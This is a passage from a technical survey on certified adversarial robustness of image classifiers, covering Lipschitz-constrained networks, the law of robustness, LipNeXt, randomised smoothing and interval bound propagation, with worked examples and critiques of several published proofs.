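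A function that is flat at the training points must change faster between them. In the two-point example with the Gaussian kernel, requiring zero slope at both points raises the Lipschitz constant from 1.40 to 1.64 and the norm from 1.52 to 1.64. The certified radius at each point falls from 0.66 to 0.61.

Zhang and Li show that without suitable regularisation, adversarial training can give a larger Lipschitz constant and a larger error on clean data than ordinary kernel regression. With a well-chosen λ, it can make both smaller than in ordinary kernel regression. This supports the explanation that Bietti and colleagues suggested for the rising spectral norms in PGD-trained networks, though only for kernel regression with small perturbations.

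### Why did nearly interpolating classifiers resist attack?

Yadav and colleagues' kernel ridge classifiers fit their training labels almost exactly, yet were more robust to attack than many networks. This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem's conditions differ from those of the experiments.

| | Interpolation theorem | Image experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Gaussian noise on every label | mostly correct class labels |
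| Dimension | fixed while n grows | 784 pixels, 60,000 images |
| Kernel | NTK, fitted exactly | Gaussian or Laplacian, with tuned width and ridge penalty |
| Attack radius | large enough to reach many training points | seldom large enough to reach another training image |
| Measure of failure | squared error | change of predicted class |

The radius and dimension make the largest difference. The theorem requires nr^d to be large, but for FashionMNIST at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the ℓ2 radius is 0.88 and nr^d is 60,000 × 0.88^784, or less than 10⁻³⁸. Real images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so this calculation exaggerates how far nr^d falls short. Even so, an attacker at this radius can rarely turn one training image into another.

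Classification also tolerates errors that count in regression. Suppose the labels are ±1 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker can reach a million training points. The largest noise value would be about 0.49, too small to change the sign of a label. Wrong class labels would be more harmful, because a model that fits them also misclassifies images close to the mislabelled ones.

The experiments show one sign of the effect the theory predicts. On FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, a stronger ridge penalty could improve accuracy under large perturbations while lowering clean accuracy. On SVHN it gave no consistent benefit. Repeating these tests with a known share of the training labels randomly changed would show how much of the measured robustness depends on clean labels.

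## Does a global norm constraint cost accuracy or demand a larger network?

A norm-based certificate limits a function's slope everywhere, although robustness matters only near the data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* reports the objection that this limit may restrict a network too much. For two classes, the limit does not exclude any robust decision rule if all functions are allowed, because every such rule has a score with a small slope everywhere. The objection is stronger for particular architectures, and fitting noisy labels with a small global slope can require a very large network.

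### The same decisions with a smaller slope

An ordinary feed-forward network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that g/L has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and makes the same decisions. It therefore has the same accuracy and the same resistance to attack, so requiring a constant of 1 rules out no such classifier. The requirement does restrict regression, where output size matters. For example, a function with slope at most 1 cannot reproduce 5x.

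As with any rescaling, the certified radii stay the same. What matters is how large the margins can be once the slope is limited.

Suppose a two-class classifier makes the correct prediction everywhere within r of each data point. Let s(x) be the signed distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by some distance changes s by at most that distance, so s has a Lipschitz constant of 1 over the whole input space. The sign of s gives the same decisions as the original classifier, and |s(x)| is at least r at each data point. The ordinary certificate, |s(x)| divided by the Lipschitz constant of 1, therefore recovers the full radius.

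Béthune and colleagues show that the signed distance function of the most accurate possible classifier has certificates at least as good as those of any other classifier with the same error.

In the earlier example of two training points a distance of 2 apart, robustness does not require a steep section. A function that stays flat within 0.8 of each point must rise with slope 5 in between, so its global constant certifies a radius of only 0.2. A straight line between the same two outputs has the same decision boundary but a slope of 1, so it certifies the full distance of 1 from each point to the boundary.

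### How far apart are the classes?

This argument starts from a robust classifier, so it leaves open whether an accurate one exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, construct one for data that they call r-separated, meaning that inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. They give each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

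and predict the class with the lowest score. For an input from class y, the score f_y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. A perturbation shorter than r changes each score by less than 1, so class y keeps the lowest score.

Their theorem states the Lipschitz constant of 1/r only for neighbourhoods of the data. But the proof uses the triangle inequality, which holds for every pair of points, so each score has this constant globally.

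Yang and colleagues checked whether real images are r-separated by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the closest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
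| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest training distance is 0.106 (about 27/255), more than three times the usual radius of 8/255.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, report similar separation between classes in the ℓ2 norm. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away, which allows a certified radius of 2.29 on those images.

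These distances show that a robust classifier can fit the images in the datasets, but not that it will be accurate on new ones. The construction requires the distance to every possible member of a class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares pixels. A new picture of a cat may be far from every dog in the training set and still be closer to one of them than to any of the training cats. Huster and colleagues expect their distance-based function to generalise poorly for a similar reason.

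*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and it stresses the amount of training data. Brau and colleagues cite its finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy in the most robust networks they trained. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gaps for two of the training methods.

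Accuracy and robustness conflict when classes overlap. Yang and colleagues discuss an earlier theoretical example in which one feature reveals the label with occasional errors, and the others come from two bell curves with slightly different centres. Because the curves overlap, Yang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this example.

The separation argument also concerns Lipschitz constants, not RKHS norms. Every function in the Gaussian kernel's RKHS is smooth, so a distance function, which has kinks, has no finite norm there. A smooth approximation can have a finite norm, but that norm may be much larger than 1/r. Limiting an RKHS norm can therefore exclude classifiers that a Lipschitz limit would allow.

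### The loss decides which classifier training finds

Béthune and colleagues trained one 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, and another to reproduce the signed distance to a snowflake-shaped curve with very fine corners. These experiments show that a 1-Lipschitz network can have complicated decision boundaries, but not that its certificates are large, since two images with different random labels may be close together.

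Béthune and colleagues attribute part of these networks' reputation for poor accuracy to the loss. The logistic loss with temperature τ is

log( 1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x)) ).

Most software sets τ to 1. Unlike an unconstrained network, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot make up for a small τ by scaling up its output.

Suppose a training set has 90 examples at x = 1 with label +1 and 10 at x = 0 with label −1. The outputs at the two points can differ by at most 1. Minimising the average loss gives the following values.

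| τ | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 0 | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.34 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.51 | −0.49 | 100% |

The constraint allows perfect accuracy in every case, but training misclassifies the ten rare examples at every τ below about 2.83, including τ = 1. At these temperatures, larger margins on the 90 common examples still lower the loss, so training increases those margins instead of fitting the rare examples. At higher temperatures, the loss on the common examples is almost flat once they are classified correctly, and training can fit the rare ones too.

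For very small τ, the loss is approximately log 2 − τ·y·f(x)/2. Minimising it maximises the average of y·f(x), which is the average certified radius if misclassified points are given negative radii. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the two classes do not overlap.

With a large τ, training fits difficult examples with small margins and can overfit. On CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues varied the parameters of several losses and found a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With well-chosen parameters, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy. This figure is weak evidence of robustness, since the settings that favour clean accuracy tend to give small certificates.

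Béthune and colleagues prove that if training drives an unconstrained network's logistic loss to zero on data with at least two different labels, the network's Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

They also prove that, for 1-Lipschitz functions, training loss approaches test loss as the dataset grows. But this guarantee does not give a practical sample size because, by their formula, the VC dimension exceeds 10⁹²⁴ for classifiers that must reach a margin of 0.5 on the unit ball in 3,072 dimensions.

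### Why ReLU layers struggle with the absolute value

A small Lipschitz constant is harder to obtain when the only available bound is the product of the layer norms. The absolute value |x| has a slope of at most 1. A network can write it with two ReLUs:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second has weights 1 and 1. Both layers have spectral norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2. In the ℓ∞ norm, the layers have norms 1 and 2, and the product is again 2. A certificate based on this product has half the correct radius.

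Any ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes |x| has a product of spectral norms of at least 2, whatever its weights. A hidden unit with input weight w and output weight c changes the function's slope by |cw| when it switches on. The slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero, so the values of |cw| must sum to at least 2 over the hidden units. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two layers' spectral norms is at least that sum.

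Huster and colleagues prove a general result for ℓ∞ that covers any number of layers. For a function on a line, they add the total change in its slope to the absolute slopes at the two far ends, and call the sum its intrinsic variability. The argument has three steps:

1. A straight line with slope s has variability 2|s|, because the slope never changes.
2. A weighted sum of functions has at most the weighted sum of their variabilities, with absolute values for the weights.
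3. Applying a ReLU never increases the variability.

If distance is measured in ℓ∞, a network whose layer norms multiply to k therefore has a variability of at most 2k along any line. The absolute value has variability 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so it requires k ≥ 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and ten turns has variability 22, so it requires k ≥ 11, although its true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

Huster and colleagues extend this limit to ℓ2 in one sentence, arguing that a matrix's ℓ2 norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. That is false for a column of two ones, whose ℓ2 norm is √2 and ℓ∞ norm is 1. Even if it were true, constraining the ℓ2 norm would allow more networks than constraining the ℓ∞ norm, so the limit would not carry over. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument does establish the ℓ2 limit for |x|, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

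They trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its layer norms. A stronger penalty enlarged the certified region at first, then stopped helping while clean accuracy kept falling. The same pattern appeared on the training images, and adding layers helped little. These networks were underfitting, which is a different problem from the poor generalisation of later robust classifiers.

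A bound on both layers together can be tighter. Huster and colleagues examined one that considers every combination of hidden units being on or off. For |x|, the possible slopes are 1, −1 and, with both units on, 0, so the bound is exactly 1. But the bound can still be loose, because it counts combinations that never occur. For ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), it is 2, although the slope never exceeds 1 because the two units are never on together.

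### Activations that preserve length

Another solution is to change the activation. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) introduces GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector and of the gradients that pass back through the layer, whereas a ReLU sets every negative value to zero.

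A GroupSort network can compute |x| with a first layer that outputs x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turns these into |x|. Both layers have spectral norm 1, so the product of their norms now equals the function's true Lipschitz constant. With ReLUs and the same first layer, the negative value is set to zero, and a last layer of norm 1 that treats both sides equally can only produce |x|/2.

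GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. The proof uses the fact that, for any two inputs, these networks can match any pair of output values the Lipschitz limit allows. They can also represent the maximum or minimum of any two functions they already represent, and combining enough functions this way gets arbitrarily close to the target.

The theorem limits the ℓ2 norm of each row of the first weight matrix and the ℓ∞ norm of every later matrix. In practice, Béthune and colleagues use orthogonal matrices, which preserve ℓ2 length, because these work best. Brau and colleagues caution that the theorem does not immediately transfer to the ℓ2 setting.

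ReLUs can also work if the layer has a different form. The residual layer

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ · ReLU(θx + b)

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any weights θ and b, where ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm. For a single input with θ = −1 and b = 0, it becomes x + 2·ReLU(−x), which is exactly |x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that networks with such layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. The weakness that Huster and colleagues found thus comes from bounding each linear layer separately around a ReLU, not from the ReLU alone. For functions with several outputs, which multi-class classifiers need, Brau and colleagues describe the question as open.

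### A separate obstacle for ℓ∞

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, used functions of binary inputs to identify a further obstacle for ℓ∞ perturbations. It arises for the majority function, whose input is a list of d zeros and ones, with d odd, and whose label depends on which value is more common. Any two different lists are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a function built from distances certifies a radius of 1/2 for every list.

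Now suppose each layer of a network has an ℓ∞ norm of at most 1, and the activations are ReLUs or any other elementwise 1-Lipschitz function. The input starts as all zeros, and its coordinates switch to 1 in random order.

1. At any given step, a first-layer unit changes by the weight of the coordinate that switches. Its weights have absolute values that sum to at most 1, so the average change over all orders is at most 1/d.
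2. The activation cannot increase this change.
3. A unit in the next layer combines these values with weights whose absolute values again sum to at most 1, so its average change is also at most 1/d. The same holds for every later layer.

The majority changes at the middle step, where the output also changes by at most 1/d on average. Some pair of lists on opposite sides therefore has margins that sum to at most 1/d, and at least one of them has a certified radius of at most 1/(2d). With 101 inputs, the radius is at most 0.005 instead of 0.5, however deep or wide the network is.

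Sorting avoids the problem because it acts on several values together. The median of the inputs has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1 and always equals the majority value. A single GroupSort layer can find the median by sorting the whole list, but sorting in groups of two takes several layers. Image classification may not resemble a majority vote, so this example does not predict how much accuracy a particular ℓ∞ network will lose.

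### The law of robustness

Even with a suitable architecture, a network may need many parameters to be smooth. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, studied n random points on a sphere in d dimensions with random labels of ±1. They conjectured that any two-layer network with k hidden units that fits such data has a Lipschitz constant of at least

c · √(n/k),

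for some constant c > 0. Fitting the labels takes only about n/d units, but the Lipschitz constant is then of order √d. Keeping it bounded takes about n units, or one per data point.

With n units, a simple construction works when d is large. The points are then far apart, and each can have its own ReLU that switches on only nearby:

f(x) = Σ 10 · yᵢ · ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9).

At xᵢ, only unit i is on, and it contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 times the label. No two units are ever on together, so the slope never exceeds 10.

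Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for much more general models. If a model with p parameters has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − η, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(η/σ) · √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem makes three main assumptions.

- **Data.** The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most of them. Points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
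- **Noise.** The labels contain randomness that the input does not explain, with average variance σ² > 0.
- **Weights.** The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change to them causes only a limited change in the function.

The proof first considers a single fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. This function is nearly constant on most inputs, so the probability that it fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms. One of these functions is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

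CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of dimension d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore the constants and the factor η/σ, √(nd/p) is about 3.9 for a network with p = 10 million parameters and 0.39 for one with a billion.

These values show how the bound scales, but they cannot be used directly in a certificate. The theorem's standard examples have inputs of length about 1, while CIFAR-10 images have a length of roughly 30, so a slope of 3.9 on the theorem's scale is only 0.13 per unit of pixel distance. Images also vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. With an effective dimension of 31, the slope for ten million parameters would fall from 3.9 to 0.39 on the theorem's scale.

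Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. The law predicts between one and ten million parameters, depending on the effective dimension. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion, at least ten times as many as robust networks had at the time. They call this comparison highly speculative. It also compares an ℓ2 theorem about training error with ℓ∞ results on test images.

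### Which assumptions can go?

The limit on the weights is necessary for networks with three layers. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with a single parameter, whose value selects a function from an enormous list. The network fits at least three quarters of the random labels on up to 2^d/100 points with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2), far below what the law would require of a one-parameter model.

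*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit for two-layer networks with ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. The proof covers Gaussian data and data distributed uniformly on a sphere, and gives the conjectured √(n/k) up to one logarithmic factor.

The argument again uses the change in slope where a ReLU switches on. Each distinct switching surface has points that lie on no other, so other units cannot cancel the change there. On a ball, the slope of an L-Lipschitz function can jump by at most 2L, which limits the strength of each unit after redundant ones are merged. A function written with huge weights can therefore always be rewritten with moderate ones. This argument fails for smooth activations, and most of those cases remain open. Shmalo also gives a ReLU network with 2n units that fits any labels between −1 and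 1 on nearly orthogonal points, with a Lipschitz constant below 5.

Other work changes the law's assumptions about the loss or the data. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extend the law to Bregman divergence losses, which More and colleagues note include common classification losses, and to models with several outputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without isoperimetry, p of order n rather than nd may be enough for some distributions. More and colleagues cite its bound of order n^(1/d) for general bounded data. For CIFAR-10's n and d, that expression is 1.004, so the bound hardly restricts anything.

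### From fitting noise to resisting attack

The law applies only when training error falls below the noise level, σ². Suppose 10% of labels of ±1 are flipped at random. A model that outputs 0.8 times the true label has an expected squared error of 0.36, which equals σ², so the law sets no minimum on its slope until it starts to fit the flipped labels. Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggest stopping training at the noise level. Early stopping protected the kernel models in the previous section in the same way. Most benchmark images have unambiguous labels, so it is unclear what value of σ² applies to them.

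When the law applies, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L is also a lower bound on the kernel norm, since L ≤ ‖f‖_H for a non-expansive feature map. A small network that fits noise therefore cannot have a small Lipschitz constant or a small kernel norm.

A large parameter count does not guarantee robustness, because ordinary training may still find a steep function. A robust fit also does not guarantee accuracy on new data. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough for a robust fit by placing a smooth bump on every training point, with the label as its height. This function memorises the training set and is zero everywhere else, so it is useless for new inputs that are not close to a training point.

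The law bounds a network's steepest slope anywhere, not its slope at typical inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient and still have a large Lipschitz constant. A network smaller than the law requires might therefore resist attacks on most inputs, even though any certificate based on its global Lipschitz constant would be small.

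Local robustness can still require a large network. Bubeck and Sellke cite a related result that models need a VC dimension of order nd to robustly fit every possible labelling of every well-separated set of n inputs, even though robustness is required only near the data. Real labels follow patterns, so a network that has to fit only those labels may need far fewer parameters.

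## How close do certified networks come to adversarially trained ones?

The gap depends mostly on whether the two networks have the same size and training data. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared two small convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The adversarially trained network had 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the one trained for certification had 35.8% certified accuracy. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model reaches about 74%, but it used 300 million generated images and far more computation.

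Certified networks are proved robust in three main ways. Some have layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, some take a vote over noisy copies of the input, and some have outputs that are easy to bound with interval arithmetic.

### Layers that preserve length

In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer can increase a distance, so the certified ℓ2 radius is the margin divided by √2.

Capping each layer's spectral norm at 1 makes this certificate valid but often weak. A capped matrix may preserve length in one direction and shrink it in all the others, so after many layers the scores barely change with the input and the margins are small. An orthogonal matrix avoids this shrinkage because it preserves the length of every vector. It also stretches no direction more than another, which avoids the misalignment between layers that made the earlier products of spectral norms loose.

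Brau and colleagues sort the methods for obtaining such matrices by where they impose the constraint.

- **In the loss.** Parseval networks add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when W is orthogonal. Training brings W close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee it.
- **In the layer.** Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer applies a function of θ that is always orthogonal. One choice is exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2 by 2 matrix, this is a rotation whose angle depends on θ.
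- **In the optimiser.** Training starts from an orthogonal matrix and moves only to other orthogonal matrices.

Most published methods are of the second kind, but they must compute the function and differentiate through it for every layer at every training step. This is harder for convolutions. Several methods transform the image into frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency, and make each matrix orthogonal.

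The activation should also preserve length, so these networks usually sort pairs of values (GroupSort) instead of using ReLUs. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

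To certify radius ε, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of more than √2·ε, or 0.60 for ε = 108/255. Ordinary cross-entropy includes no target margin, so researchers modify it. One common loss subtracts √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, so the loss stays high until the margin is large enough. Another adds an extra class whose score is the second-highest class score plus √2·ε. The network certifies an image exactly when this extra class does not have the highest score.

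Brau and colleagues show why the margin alone is a poor measure of robustness. At one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. At the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

### How LipNeXt works

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built the largest 1-Lipschitz networks in their comparison, with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier ones had at most 32 million, and their accuracy soon stopped improving as they grew.

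LipNeXt imposes orthogonality in the optimiser. An ordinary gradient step would add a matrix to W and destroy its orthogonality. LipNeXt instead removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices and converts the rest into a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. It then updates

W ← W · exp(A).

The exponential of such an A is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, so LipNeXt approximates it with I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05. It adds one or two more terms for larger steps and computes the full exponential only when the norm reaches 1.

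The shortcut introduces a small error, since

(I + A + A²/2)ᵀ (I + A + A²/2) = I + A⁴/4.

Each such update can therefore raise the singular values of W, by less than one part in a million. These errors add up over many updates, and a singular value above 1 would invalidate a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1. To correct them, LipNeXt replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

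LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts. It moves some channels of the image representation one position up, down, left or right and leaves the others in place. Values shifted past one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges numbers and preserves the representation's length exactly.

Hu and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Their proof assumes equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality without proving it, and the theorem fails for filters as wide as the image. For example, the filter (½, ½, ½, −½) preserves length on a ring of four pixels.

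The result does hold for filters up to about half the image's width, by a different argument. A length-preserving convolution must give perpendicular outputs for an image with one bright pixel and any shifted copy of it, so shifted copies of the filter must also be perpendicular. If the filter has two or more non-zero weights, some shift makes only the first and last of them overlap. Their product isn't zero, so those copies aren't perpendicular.

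A complete LipNeXt block computes

z = σ( M Rᵀ S( R(x + p) ) + b ),

where R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, S is the shift, b is a bias and p is a learned pattern that marks each position. R lets the network choose which mixtures of channels to shift. The activation σ takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels, 75% by default, and leaves the rest unchanged. With a share of 50%, it can represent the sorting of pairs, if a fixed rotation comes before it and the reverse rotation after it.

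LipNeXt combines information from different positions mostly by shifting channels. A 256-million-parameter version reached 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of its channels shifted, 62.2% with none shifted and 79.0% with all shifted.

### What LipNeXt certifies

The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii, all in per cent. AOL is an earlier design with nearly orthogonal layers, and BRONet is a 2025 design with orthogonal convolutions. "Generated data" means extra training images from a diffusion model.

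| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
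| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At radius 108/255, adding generated images to the training data raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 43.3% to 54.9%. BRONet, which is about a quarter of the size, came within 0.4 points of that result when trained with the same kind of data. The training data therefore mattered much more than the architecture. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at this radius, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

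All three radii are small. The largest is about a quarter of 1.74, the maximum ℓ2 length of a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

On ImageNet, the comparison at radius 36/255 is as follows.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
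| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's without generated images, but only half a point higher than BRONet's with them. LipNeXt also has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for radius 1. It has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier 51-million-parameter network. So no single LipNeXt has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

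The constraint still lowers accuracy much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained Swin Transformer described earlier had 77.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 20 points above the best LipNeXt, although its training started from a network that was already accurate.

Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. In 32-layer networks, certified accuracy rose steadily from 22.9% at 64 million parameters to 30.0% at one billion, about 1.8 points per doubling. Adding layers at a fixed width helped less. Going from 32 to 128 layers raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%, and 64 layers did slightly better than 128. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

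Larger LipNeXt networks are practical to train because they use bfloat16, a fast number format with only two or three significant digits. An epoch for the two-billion-parameter network took 17.8 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet. But certificates are proved for exact arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that with rounded numbers their validity depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

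Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the published code for another 1-Lipschitz method, GloRo, which uncovered errors that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at ℓ2 radius 1.58, but attacks found more counterexamples than would be possible if that figure were correct.

### A vote under Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier without restricting its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and predicts the most common class. If that class wins with probability at least p > ½, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

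radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the prediction. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

Randomised smoothing also gives a margin-over-Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier. The vote is tied at p = ½, where Φ⁻¹ is zero, so dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the certified radius. Because the noise determines the Lipschitz constant, training only has to make the base classifier accurate on noisy images.

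More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists results for ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, accuracy is 75.3% at radius 0, 26.1% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1. With σ = 0.5, accuracy at the same radii is 65.2%, 32.4% and 23.2%.

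The zero results from the limited number of samples. Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates a lower bound from a finite number of votes. A standard test uses 100,000 noisy copies and accepts a 0.1% chance of error per image. Even if every vote agrees, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

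The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. Over 10,000 test images, a 0.1% error rate allows up to ten false certificates on average. Certification is also slow. Dhar and colleagues measured 0.33 milliseconds for one pass through an ordinary ResNet-110, so 100,000 passes would take about 33 seconds per image. Hu and colleagues note that this computing time has limited most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer.

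Smoothing nevertheless seems to be ahead at larger radii on ImageNet. At radius 1, Dhar and colleagues report 35.6% certified accuracy for a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5, using a method that smooths two parts of each image separately. LipNeXt reaches 22.4% with two billion parameters. However, the smoothing figure comes from only 500 test images, and other baselines in the same table look wrong. For ordinary smoothing on ImageNet, the listed certified accuracy drops to zero at radius 0.5 for σ = 0.25 and at radius 1 for σ = 0.5, about half the maximum radii that the formula gives. The columns in that row may be misaligned.

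### Passing intervals through the layers

Most certified training for ℓ∞ perturbations uses interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit in each layer. If the inputs to a linear layer have centres μ and half-widths r, its outputs have

centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is applied to both ends of each interval. The image has a certificate if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

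The method is fast, but its bounds are loose because it treats units as if they could vary independently, and the resulting errors grow with depth. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When x is between −1 and 1, each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, so the method gives their sum a range of 0 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two units are never both positive.

Training can make a network easier to bound by minimising the loss at the worst scores the intervals allow. This regularises the network so strongly that clean accuracy falls. In practice, training with tighter bounds produces worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation that tighter bounds make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise.

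Recent methods instead combine the interval loss, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, with a loss on adversarial examples, which is a lower bound. Melis and colleagues propose AD-CERT, which starts from an adversarially trained "teacher" and trains a "student" with the same architecture to minimise

(1 − α) · KL( teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image ) + α · interval loss.

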